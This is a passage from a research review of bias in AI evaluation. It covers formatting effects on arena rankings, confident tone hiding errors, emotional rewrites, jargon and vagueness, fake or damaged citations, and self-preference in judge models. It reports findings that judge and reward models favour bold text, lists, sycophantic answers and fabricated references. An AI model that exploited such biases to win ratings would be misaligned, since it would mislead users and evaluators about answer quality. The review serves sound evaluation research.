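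There are other possible explanations. Users decide whether to continue, so the people and questions in long conversations may differ from those in short ones. The regression also counts bold phrases across the whole conversation, and ten extra phrases are less noticeable spread over five answers than in one. This dilution is probably not the whole explanation, because length is also counted across the whole conversation and its estimate fell only from 10.9% to 7.7%.

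#### Rankings and outside benchmarks

Controlling for the five formatting features left the ratings as a whole similar (a correlation of 0.985) but moved some models a long way:

| Model | No control | Formatting controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 15 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 3 | 24 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 9 | 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 37 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 | 45 | 27 |
| o4-mini | 76 | 63 |

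With length and language included, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. Compar:IA's live leaderboard has its own control for length and formatting. In July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

GPT-5.3's rise does not by itself prove that the control works. Zilinskas and colleagues tested the control by comparing the rankings with seven ability benchmarks that don't use arena votes. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

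| Benchmark | Models | No control | Formatting | Formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

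The formatting control lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, but none of the differences is large enough to rule out chance. The seven results are also not independent, because the benchmarks share many models. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium had no matching entry in the Epoch Capabilities Index, the broadest of the seven, so we can't use it to check whether moving them so far was correct.

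By contrast, the formatting control slightly raised agreement with Arena's rankings, for example from 0.768 to 0.808 with Arena's own style-controlled list. These differences could also be due to chance. If more capable models also format more, the control would remove some of the credit for ability, which could explain the fall in agreement with the benchmarks. But even a perfect style control might not improve that agreement, because tests of maths and coding don't measure everything that makes an answer to an ordinary question good.

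### Experiments and votes compared

The edited answers and the French votes can be compared for each feature:

| Feature | Judge and reward models, edited answers | People, French votes |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | Six of seven evaluators preferred it, in 78% to 99% of pairs | +27% alone, +11% with all controls |
| Lists | Five of seven clearly preferred them, in 69% to 94% of pairs | +17% alone, +2% with all controls |
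| Headers | Tested only together with other markdown | +22% alone, +7% with all controls |

The effect sizes in the two columns are not comparable, because answers on an arena differ in many ways besides formatting. Even if a judge model preferred the answer with bold text in 90% of edited pairs, bold might still raise an answer's odds of winning by only 11% in real pairs.

The two kinds of evidence agree on bold text but may disagree on lists, because the association between lists and votes nearly vanishes once the regression includes length and language. Lists may help answers win on an arena mainly because answers with lists are longer, or lists may affect people's judgments less than the models' judgments.

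The votes also don't reliably show which feature matters most. In LMSYS's regression, lists had the largest coefficient of the three formatting features, and length had a far larger one. On Compar:IA, bold ranked above both lists and length. The two sites have different users and models, and LMSYS measured each difference in proportion to the total, while Zilinskas and colleagues used the raw difference for Compar:IA.

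The experiments establish that formatting has a causal effect on the judgments of many judge models and reward models. Bold made nearly all of the evaluators that Zhang and colleagues tested prefer the bolded version of an otherwise identical answer, and lists had the same effect on most of them. Markdown as a whole had a strong effect on four of the five judges in *Judging the Judges*. Because there are exceptions, a developer has to test the particular evaluator. GPT-4 Turbo strongly favoured bold and lists, while its successor GPT-4o was close to neutral between markdown and prose. Most of these evaluators date from 2024 and none is newer than 2025, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

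### Do people vote for formatting?

There is much less causal evidence about human voters. Apart from the 30 pairs in *Judging the Judges*, the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues comes closest to a trial. To test the effect of structure, it had people recruited online judge double rewrites of answers to 100 short questions from Chatbot Arena.

The people in the study seem to have strongly preferred structure. The four reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, and Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the human rate as equal. The reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 12.6% of the pairs, the lowest rate for any of the five features. Disagreement rose to 17.3% after the researchers trained the models to stop favouring structure, although chance could account for the increase.

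A human preference of about 90% is far above the 57% in *Judging the Judges*. The larger study is the better guide, with 300 judgments from people who had no stake in the result, but the answers in its pairs differed in more than markdown. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to be "more structured", which could mean regrouping the points or giving them informative headings. The instruction for making the plain version is also unclear, because the published one is a copy of the one for removing flattery, presumably by mistake. The questions differed too, as a fifth of those behind the pairs in *Judging the Judges* asked for creative writing, where formatting helps least.

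Neither experiment had people vote on answers to their own questions. No arena seems to have published a randomised trial of formatting, although LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run one, and Zilinskas and colleagues have since called for one. Such a trial wouldn't need many votes. If removing the bold text from one of two equally good answers lowered its share of the votes from 50% to 47.4%, which matches the 11% estimate, about 2,900 votes would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the site instead randomised the formatting of each answer separately, only half of the pairs would differ in formatting, so it would need about 5,800 votes.

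Such a trial could also test whether bold text works as a signpost. Zilinskas and colleagues predict that, if it does, removing it at random would change more votes after a single message than in a longer conversation.

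## Tone, jargon, vagueness and citations

Tone is harder to isolate than formatting, because making an answer sound more confident means rewriting its sentences, which can change what they claim.

### Confident answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether people overlook mistakes in confident text. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, often with an extra instruction that the raters never saw. One instruction asked for a cautious, uncertain answer, as if the model didn't know the topic, and another asked for an authoritative, persuasive one. There were also two instructions about wording, one for simple language and one for complex language.

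Separate groups of crowd workers rated the 1,500 answers for quality, for errors, and for assertiveness and complexity. Those looking for errors were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The hidden instructions could also change how many mistakes the models really made, so Hosking and colleagues checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error. The table shows how often each group reported a factual error, excluding answers in which the model refused to help.

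| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowd workers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, although the researchers found about twice as many errors in those as in the cautious ones. The crowd workers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate for cautious answers, but at about a tenth of it for assertive answers. Complex language had little effect on the crowd workers' error reports.

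Judging from the percentages, the researchers probably checked only about 50 to 60 answers per instruction. With so few, chance could easily explain why the gap was larger for assertive answers than for answers with no instruction. The contrast between assertive and cautious answers is stronger evidence, but the cautious instruction changed much more than the tone. It raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and excluding the refusals may have left easier questions in the cautious group. The remaining cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

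One of the prompts asked how to make sloe gin. With no hidden instruction, the model Command 52B gave a recipe. With the cautious instruction, it wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin. With the assertive instruction, it gave a different recipe that involved boiling the berries. Because the instructions changed the content as well as the tone, the experiment measured the total effect of each instruction. Isolating the effect of tone would require showing raters the same flawed recipe in a cautious version and a confident one.

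The crowd workers also missed errors they could have caught by reading carefully, without looking up any facts. The researchers found repetition in 10.5% of the assertive answers, but the crowd workers found it in only 1.2%. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an early impression of an answer and then judge its details to match. In another test, they showed raters answers that the same model had written for a different prompt. The raters marked these answers as less factual, even though their instructions said to judge the facts regardless of the request. Cautious answers had the lowest quality ratings of all. If a bad impression leads people to report more errors, that could also explain why the crowd workers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, when the researchers found fewer.

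Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality ratings, so training a model on people's ratings could make it sound more certain. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence of such an effect, because the models also differed in other ways.

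### Emotional answers

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, studied how emotional language affects judge models. Their testing framework, CALM, changes an answer or the judging prompt and checks whether the verdict stays the same. The share of verdicts that do is the robustness rate. For the test of emotion, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a better and a worse answer to questions on maths and science, then rewrote the better one in an emotional tone. These are the robustness rates:

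| Judge | Cheerful | Sad | Angry | Fearful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80% | 66% | 64% | 64% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 68% | 27% | 37% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 34% | 24% | 36% |
| GLM-4 | 77% | 31% | 38% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| Qwen2 72B | 73% | 31% | 28% | 24% |

These changes are far too large to be random variation, because every judge gave the same verdict at least 97% of the time when it was given an unaltered pair twice. The judges were also specifically penalising emotion. When GPT-4 Turbo made the worse answer emotional instead, 87% to 99% of verdicts stayed the same, presumably because the judges already rated the other answer higher. Sadness, anger and fear affected GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest judge, the least.

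In one published example, the question is whether "laughter" would be on a dictionary page with the guide words "lever" and "litter". Both answers correctly say no. Claude 3.5 Sonnet first preferred the more formal answer, but switched to the other when the formal one was rewritten in an angry tone, with the line "Get it right!" It still described the angry answer as more technically precise, but added that the tone might put users off. In neither verdict did Claude mention that both versions of the formal answer wrongly placed "laughter" after "litter", when it comes before "lever".

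### Skew and miscalibration

Many readers would also dislike an answer that shouted at them. To find out where evaluators and people differ, Bharadwaj and colleagues measured the preferences of both for length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used two measures. For each counterfactual pair i, let mᵢ be 1 if the model prefers the version with more of the feature and 0 otherwise. Let hᵢ be 1 if most of the human raters prefer that version and 0 otherwise. For N pairs,

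skew rate = (1/N) Σ mᵢ

miscalibration rate = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|.

The skew rate is how often the model prefers the version with more of the feature, and replacing mᵢ with hᵢ gives the human skew rate. The miscalibration rate is how often the model and the human majority disagree. Suppose a model and a group of people compare jargon-filled and plain versions of ten answers:

| Number of pairs | Model prefers | People prefer |
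|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jargon | Jargon |
| 4 | Jargon | Plain |
| 1 | Plain | Jargon |
| 4 | Plain | Plain |

The model's skew rate is 50% and the human skew rate is 20%. The model and the people disagree on five of the ten pairs, so the miscalibration rate is also 50%. Two evaluators with the same skew rate can still disagree often. If the model had preferred jargon in two pairs and people had preferred it in two other pairs, both skew rates would be 20% and the miscalibration rate would be 40%.

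### Results for the five features

Like the test of structure, the tests of the other four features each used 100 double-rewritten pairs with three human votes per pair. The questions for length and jargon also came from Chatbot Arena. To test sycophancy, Bharadwaj and colleagues generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. To test vagueness, they used research questions about language technology.

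The evaluators were three judge models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and four reward models trained on the same collection of preference data. These are the average results for the reward models:

| Feature | Human skew | Reward model skew | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | Below 44% |
| Structure | Same as the models | 89.5% | 12.6% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | Above 50% |
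| Sycophancy | About 50% | Slightly lower | 40.6% |
| Vagueness | Much lower | About 61% | Above 50% |

(The limit for length follows from the average miscalibration across the five features, which was 39.4%.)

The reward models were nearly neutral about jargon (a skew rate of 47.5%), while people clearly preferred plain language (20.9%). The high miscalibration for jargon therefore comes mostly from the models not sharing people's dislike of it. If the models and people had chosen independently at these rates, they would have disagreed on about 49% of pairs (0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209). They disagreed slightly more often than that, so the models were no better than chance at identifying the pairs where people preferred the version with jargon. A model that always chose the plain version would have disagreed with people on only 20.9% of pairs.

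The judge models differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also preferred the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models had no such preference, so judge models and reward models can have different biases on the same pairs.

#### How reliable the human votes are

Miscalibration is measured with the majority vote as the correct answer, but the raters often disagreed with one another. To measure agreement, Bharadwaj and colleagues gave each pair 1 point for a unanimous vote and two-thirds of a point for a two-to-one vote. Three people voting by coin toss would average 75%, because a quarter of their votes would be unanimous. The real raters averaged 71.9% for length, 74.1% for sycophancy, 77.3% for jargon, 80.7% for structure and 85.7% for vagueness. The comparison is rough because the real raters could also call a tie,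 which makes unanimous votes rarer.

The majority's choice on a single pair about length or sycophancy may therefore be close to arbitrary, and even an excellent evaluator would often disagree with it. The skew rates are more reliable. For example, if each person preferred plain language 70% of the time regardless of the answer, votes on single pairs would look inconsistent, but the overall preference for plain language would still be clear.

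Raters agreed most about vagueness, but the raters for those pairs were three of the study's authors, who knew what the pairs were meant to test. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this rating themselves because the questions needed specialist knowledge.

#### What the pairs compared

The vagueness pairs differ in substance as well as style. GPT-4o made each specific version by choosing the most relevant point in a vague answer and explaining it in more depth, at about the same length. For a question about how language-technology researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions, the specific answer discusses how models such as BERT can be adapted for the task, while the vague one briefly covers data, methods, applications and challenges. Evaluators who chose the vague answer may have valued its broader coverage, though its lack of detail is a real fault for a research question.

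The human skew rate of 20.9% for jargon is specific to this study's raters and questions. GPT-4o was instructed to write for technically proficient readers, but the raters were members of the public and the questions were short and general. In the study's example, a sentence about exercise keeping blood pressure healthy becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Most people would prefer the original, but specialists reading about their own field might prefer precise technical terms.

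### Where the reward models may have learned it

Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how much the two versions in each pair differed in the feature, and correlated this difference with which version was chosen. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people, who slightly tended to prefer the version with less of the feature, and +0.36 for the reward models, which tended to prefer the version with more. The average for people combines features they liked, such as structure, with ones they disliked, such as jargon.

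To look for the source of the models' preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. Annotators had chosen the list 65.5% of the time when only one answer was formatted as a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained jargon. The raters in the experiment, by contrast, clearly preferred plain language.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more when little else differs between the answers. Another possibility is that expertise is a confounder. Technical terms may tend to accompany expertise in ordinary answers, so annotators could have chosen some jargon-filled answers because those answers were better informed. A reward model trained on those choices could then learn to favor the jargon itself. The experiment's pairs were supposed to change the terms without adding expertise, which would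 explain why the raters saw no advantage in the jargon.

Further training the reward models on pairs in which the rejected answer contained added jargon lowered their skew rate for jargon from 47.5% to about 22%, almost the same as people's. Their miscalibration fell by 17 percentage points to roughly a third, but two independent evaluators with these skew rates would also disagree on about a third of pairs. The models learned to choose jargon less often, but there is no sign that they got better at identifying the cases where people liked it.

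For vagueness, the same method lowered the skew rate by 30 points and miscalibration by 23. For length, it lowered the skew rate by 15 points but miscalibration by only 3, which could be chance. The models' scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

### Fake references and damaged reference lists

References can make an answer look well researched even if nobody checks them. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024) added fabricated references to answers and, according to Ye and colleagues, found that this could make judge models less accurate. Ye and colleagues used the same approach in CALM, where GPT-4 Turbo invented a book, a quotation from a famous person or a web address and inserted it into one answer in a pair.

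The table gives the share of verdicts that stayed the same. The first column is for judges that saw an unaltered pair twice.

| Judge | No change | Fake book | Fake quotation | Fake web address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91% | 63% | 66% | 70% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86% | 84% | 84% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 80% | 75% | 81% |
| GLM-4 | 88% | 77% | 76% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92% | 86% | 86% | 88% |
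| Qwen2 72B | 90% | 79% | 75% | 81% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its verdict much more often when an answer contained a fake reference. GPT-4 Turbo's robustness rates look similar to Claude's, but it changed its verdict almost as often without any edit, so the fake references had little measurable effect on it. For the other judges, some of the increase may come from making any edit to the answer, as Yang and colleagues' paraphrase tests suggest. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length would therefore be a better control.

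The robustness rate also doesn't show which answer gained. A judge that penalised an answer for citing a fake reference would lower the rate as much as one that favoured the answer because of it. A fabricated source is a false claim, so changing the verdict can be the right response.

Ye and colleagues illustrate the problem with two answers about global poverty. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the first, then switched to the second after they added a fake web address to it. They say the model used the address to justify its choice. But the published verdict praises the second answer for its World Bank statistics, which were there before the edit, and doesn't mention the address. GPT-3.5 Turbo also reversed 9% of its verdicts with no edit, so this example doesn't establish that the address caused the switch.

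In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) tested judge models in the opposite way, by damaging existing references. They used 169 pairs of answers to research questions from ResearchQA and left the main text of each answer unchanged. In each pair, they altered one answer's reference list by giving the sources future or incorrect past publication dates, scrambling the words in their titles or swapping their web addresses.

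The first three changes made all four judge models less likely to choose the damaged answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Swapping the web addresses, which left every link pointing to the wrong paper, lowered the rate by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was clear for only two judges. The judges couldn't open the links, so they had little chance of detecting the swap.

The judges reacted to the references, but not in proportion to how implausible the references were. Every judge penalised wrong past dates more than future ones, by 2.7 to 9.2 points, even though a paper from the future is obviously impossible. This may be because the random past dates made the sources look outdated.

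### Citations and researchers' votes

To study people's preferences on a larger scale, Hou and colleagues analysed votes from SciArena, a site where researchers compare AI answers to questions about the scientific literature. They used 12,249 comparisons in which both answers had citations and one answer won. The votes came from 102 researchers and covered 23 models. Both models in each pair had the same retrieved papers to work from.

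Their regression resembles style control. It includes how the two answers differ in number of citations, diversity and age of the cited sources, length, and amount of content that the other answer lacks. It also lets a model's strength vary by question type, and the effects of some features vary by model pair and by subject.

Citation diversity is the Shannon entropy of the sources,

H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ,

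where pⱼ is the share of the answer's citations that refer to source j. An answer that cites one paper four times has a diversity of 0. If three citations refer to one paper and the fourth to another, the diversity is 0.81, and if all four refer to different papers it is 2. Citing each of those four papers three times also gives 2, although the number of citations is now 12. When the regression holds diversity constant, an increase in the number of citations therefore mostly means more repeated references to the same papers.

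The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead in a feature increases by one standard deviation. Asterisks mark estimates that are statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Feature | Researchers | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity of sources | +1.8* | +7.5* | +5.2* | +6.2* | +7.0* |
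| Number of citations | −3.5* | −2.1* | +1.4 | −0.4 | −12.8* |
| Length | −1.2 | +10.1* | +11.1* | +9.4* | 0.0 |
| Content the other answer lacks | +4.2* | +11.3* | +13.5* | +18.0* | +9.2* |

Researchers slightly preferred answers with more diverse sources and fewer citations. All four judge models preferred diverse sources more strongly than the researchers did. The number of citations had no clear effect on Gemma's or Qwen's judgments but a strong negative effect on Skywork-Critic's. Skywork-Critic was also the only judge that didn't favour longer answers. Hou and colleagues suggest that this is because its developers trained it specifically to evaluate answers. The age of the sources had no clear effect on the researchers or any of the judges.

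The researchers could open the cited papers, but the judge models received only the answers. A judge model's preference for diverse sources therefore can't depend on whether the papers support the claims, except through information about those papers from its training.

Human votes on the 169 ResearchQA pairs showed the same pattern. More diverse sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 11.7 points and more citations lowered it by 6.5, although the second result was barely statistically significant. People were also 10.1 points less likely to choose an answer with one standard deviation more mismatches between its in-text citations and its reference list. None of the judge models clearly penalised these mismatches, although they can be found without opening the sources.

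### A preference for more citations

By contrast, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, found that users tended to prefer answers with more citations. Search Arena, a section of Chatbot Arena where users compared models that could search the web, collected about 12,000 votes in seven weeks. In a Bradley–Terry model with added style terms, the coefficient for the number of citations was +0.209. If the coefficient is scaled in the usual way, an answer with one standard deviation more citations would win an otherwise even contest about 55% of the time.

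The type of source mattered less. Citing technology sites, community blogs and social media had small positive coefficients, while citing Wikipedia had a small negative one (−0.071). Miroyan and colleagues examined some of the rejected answers and suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or not recent enough. In one example, a user asking about sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet with more up-to-date information.

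Miroyan and colleagues also checked whether the citations supported the claims they were attached to. For about 800 conversations, Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and compared each claim with the page it cited. The coefficient was 0.29 for the number of supporting citations and 0.27 for the number of irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

This suggests that users gave irrelevant citations almost as much credit as useful ones. However, some irrelevant citations were to pages that were loosely related to the claim or differed from it only subtly, so users would have had to read them closely to notice the mismatch. Answers that make more claims also tend to have more citations of both kinds. If users liked those answers for their extra information, both coefficients could be positive even if nobody looked at the citations. Miroyan and colleagues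 describe their analysis as correlational, as do Hou and colleagues.

#### How both results could be true

The two studies may disagree because their regressions hold different things constant. Suppose each new source adds 0.2 to an answer's strength in the Bradley–Terry model, perhaps because it brings new information, and each repeated citation subtracts 0.05 because it clutters the text. Readers compare three answers:

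| Answer | Sources | Citations | Strength from citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.6 |
| C | 8 | 12 | 1.4 |

B and C both have more citations than A, but C beats A 65% of the time and B beats it only 45% of the time. If most real pairs resembled A and C, a regression that included only the number of citations could therefore give a positive effect. Adding the diversity of the sources to the regression would make the effect of extra citations negative, even with the same readers and votes.

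Unlike Miroyan and colleagues, Hou and colleagues included diversity. Length may matter in the same way, because Hou and colleagues controlled for length and content, but Miroyan and colleagues seem to have estimated the citation coefficient without controlling for length. On Search Arena, length had an even larger coefficient (0.334), and longer answers have room for more citations, so some of the apparent preference for citations may be a preference for longer answers.

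The sites also differ in ways that could affect what readers can infer from a citation. SciArena gave both models the same papers, so an extra citation rarely meant a wider search. On Search Arena, each model did its own search, so an answer with more citations may have drawn on more information. SciArena's voters were researchers, who may be less impressed by a long list of references than the general public. The type of question is a less likely explanation, because the number of citations on Search Arena had its largest effect on prompts that asked for analysis, which are probably the closest to SciArena's questions about research.

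Miroyan and colleagues released their data, including the URLs each model retrieved, so other researchers could add length and source diversity to the Search Arena regression and see whether the coefficient for citation count becomes negative.

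## Paraphrase tests of self-preference in language-model judges

Judge models often compare their own answers with those of other models, for instance when GPT-4 ranks a group of models that includes GPT-4. They tend to choose their own, and there are at least four possible reasons. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia:

- The judge's answer may be better. It says Canberra, and the rival's answer says Sydney.
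- Its style may be familiar. Both answers say Canberra, but one uses phrases that the judge itself tends to produce.
- It may state what the judge believes. The judge wrote Sydney, still takes Sydney to be right when it judges, and so rejects Canberra.
- The judge may recognise its own writing and favour the answer because of who wrote it.

The first reason is good judging. The other three can make a judge choose its own answer even when that answer is no better, and they need different remedies. Paraphrasing might hide a familiar style or a recognisable author, but it can't correct a judge's false belief about Australia.

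### Do judges recognise their own text?

The idea that recognition causes self-preference comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarise 2,000 news articles. They then showed each model its own summary beside one by another model or a person, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

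Panickssery and colleagues had no human ratings of the summaries, but they could still tell that something other than quality affected the verdicts. If two models always agreed on which of their two summaries was better, the rates at which they preferred their own would add up to 100%. The actual rates added up to more, so for some articles both models preferred their own summaries.

Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After 500 examples, both were over 90% accurate, and their preference for their own summaries had increased with their accuracy. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary, showed the same relationship between accuracy and preference. The researchers treat this as evidence that recognition causes preference, but not as proof. Alternatively, training a model to choose its own summary when asked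 which one it wrote may have also made it choose that summary when asked which one is better. The unrelated tasks can't rule this out, because they didn't train the models to choose their own text.

Later studies disagree about whether models recognise their own text. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models had to say which of the ten had written a passage, and they did little better than chance. Some scored well when asked only whether a passage was their own, but mainly because they nearly always said no. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Davidson and colleagues in which models asked to pick out their own answer picked the one that seemed best. A model that did this would show a strong correlation between "recognition" and preference without recognising its own text.

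Models process their own text differently from other models' text, whether or not they can report it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how uncertain models were about each next token as they read answers. Each of five models was less uncertain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The difference was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

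### Familiar text and perplexity

A judge might favour its own text because the text is predictable, without identifying the author. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th of N tokens in a text, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A text's perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of one half, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of one tenth. A model usually gives higher probabilities to the tokens in its own text than to those in other text, so its own text has lower perplexity.

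Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this explanation on human votes from Chatbot Arena. They first measured self-preference in eight judges as

bias = P(judge prefers own | people prefer own) − P(judge prefers rival | people prefer rival).

GPT-4 had the highest bias score, 0.52. It agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs (94.5%) where they preferred its answer, but in only 118 of the 278 pairs (42.5%) where they preferred the rival's. The bias score is the difference between these two rates.

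However, a perfect judge could get a score like this if its own answers were usually better and the human votes were noisy. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 95% of pairs, and people vote for the better answer 90% of the time. People then prefer the rival's answer in 14% of pairs (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1), but these include only 4.5% of all pairs where the rival's answer is also better. A judge with no self-preference that always chose the better answer would agree with people 32% of the time when they prefer the rival's answer and 99% of the time in the rest, which gives a bias score of 0.67.

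The perplexity test compared judges with people on answers that differed in perplexity by similar amounts. Four of six open models favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For most models, this preference was about the same whether or not one of the answers was their own. Wataoka and colleagues therefore suggest that self-preference is a side effect of a preference for familiar text.

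They couldn't get perplexities for GPT-4, so the explanation remains untested for the judge with the highest bias score. Their data are also observational. Predictable answers may be clearer or more conventional, and a judge could be responding to those qualities rather than to predictability itself.

### Replacing two words

An experiment can change how familiar or recognisable an answer is without changing what it claims. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, did this using QuALITY, a reading test of 2,086 multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words. Five models each chose an option and gave a short reason. Each model then judged pairs of answers that always included its own, in both orders. Mahbub and Feng kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer chose the correct option, and only the verdicts that stayed the same in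 both orders.

This makes it possible to identify harmful self-preference, where a judge chooses its own wrong answer over a correct one. DeepSeek-V3, the strongest of the five models, had the better answer in 66% of its pairs but chose its own in 73%. Across the pairs in which the judge was wrong, choosing an answer as better had a correlation of 0.63 with identifying it as its own.

Mahbub and Feng then had another model, Llama 3.3 70B, replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. It avoided words that appeared in the question. After this small change, the judges identified their own answers less often, especially the stronger judges, and all five became more likely to choose the correct rival answer. Four additional judges gave similar results:

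| Judge | Chose the correct rival: original | After synonyms | Identified own answer: original | After synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The changes are modest, and three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Mistral Small also fits the recognition account poorly, because it hardly ever identified its own answers, yet the synonyms improved its verdicts the most.

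#### Checking for damaged quality

Replacing words with synonyms can make a sentence clumsier, and a judge might reject the edited answer for that reason alone. Mahbub and Feng therefore showed the same pairs, before and after the edit, to judges that had written neither answer. If the edit had made the answer worse, these third-party judges should also have chosen it less often.

Suppose the synonyms make a judge choose its own answer 6 percentage points less often, while third-party judges choose that same answer 1 point less often. About 1 point of that drop is then due to lower quality, and the other 5 come from something specific to a judge reading its own text. In the experiment, every judge was much more sensitive to the edits when the edited answer was its own. Thirty paid annotators compared 500 answers with their edited versions, five per pair, and found no difference in quality.

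The third-party control makes damaged quality an unlikely explanation, but it can't distinguish recognition from familiarity. Mahbub and Feng chose synonyms because programs that detect AI text use a similar method. A small edit raises a text's perplexity most for the model that wrote it, so it could make an answer less familiar to that model, and so less likely to be preferred, even if the model never recognised the answer as its own.

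Reducing self-preference can also make a judge reject its own correct answers. When Mahbub and Feng included the pairs in which the judge was right, overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges and fell for three. The changes ranged from a 5.4% gain for Llama 3.1 8B to a 2.8% loss for DeepSeek-V3.

The researchers also tested two judges on code. Another model restyled the judge's own faulty program, and the researchers kept the new version only if it gave the same output on every test. The judges then compared these programs with correct ones by six other models. Restyling led them to choose the correct program more often in 8 of the 12 pairings of judge and other model, and made no difference in the other 4. Against programs by GPT-3.5, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 23% to 55%, while the rate at which it identified its own program barely changed (13.6% and 14.3%). The samples were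 small, but here too the verdicts improved without a matching fall in self-recognition.

### When the judge paraphrases its rival

If judges favour their own style, putting both answers in that style should remove their own answer's advantage. Mahbub and Feng tested this by having each judge paraphrase the rival's answer. To their surprise, the judges then identified their own answers more often and chose their own wrong answers more often.

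They attribute this to shared belief. Once both answers are in the judge's style, they differ mainly in which option they support. A judge that chose option B when it took the test will probably still find B more convincing. It can also use that belief to guess which answer it wrote.

Belief can explain why self-preference survived the paraphrase, but it less easily explains why self-preference increased. The rival's original style may have helped it, for example by making its argument more vivid. The paraphrase may also have weakened the rival's argument, since only the rival's answer was rewritten. Showing the paraphrased pairs to third-party judges or paraphrasing both answers would test this.

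#### Swapping the reasoning

Mahbub and Feng then put style and belief in conflict. Each judge wrote a reason for the rival's correct option, and the rival wrote a reason for the judge's wrong option. The judge had to choose between the option it had picked, argued in the rival's words, and an option it had rejected, argued in its own words.

The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct option when it came with their own reasoning, while the two weaker ones became more likely to keep their original wrong option. Mahbub and Feng conclude that stronger models favour their own writing, even when it supports an option they had rejected.

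But the strength of the arguments could produce the same pattern. When the judge's own model argues for the correct option, that option gets the better argument if the model is stronger than its rival and the worse one if it is weaker. Third-party judges would help here too, because they would respond to a better argument but have no reason to favour the original judge's writing.

### How much self-preference is warranted?

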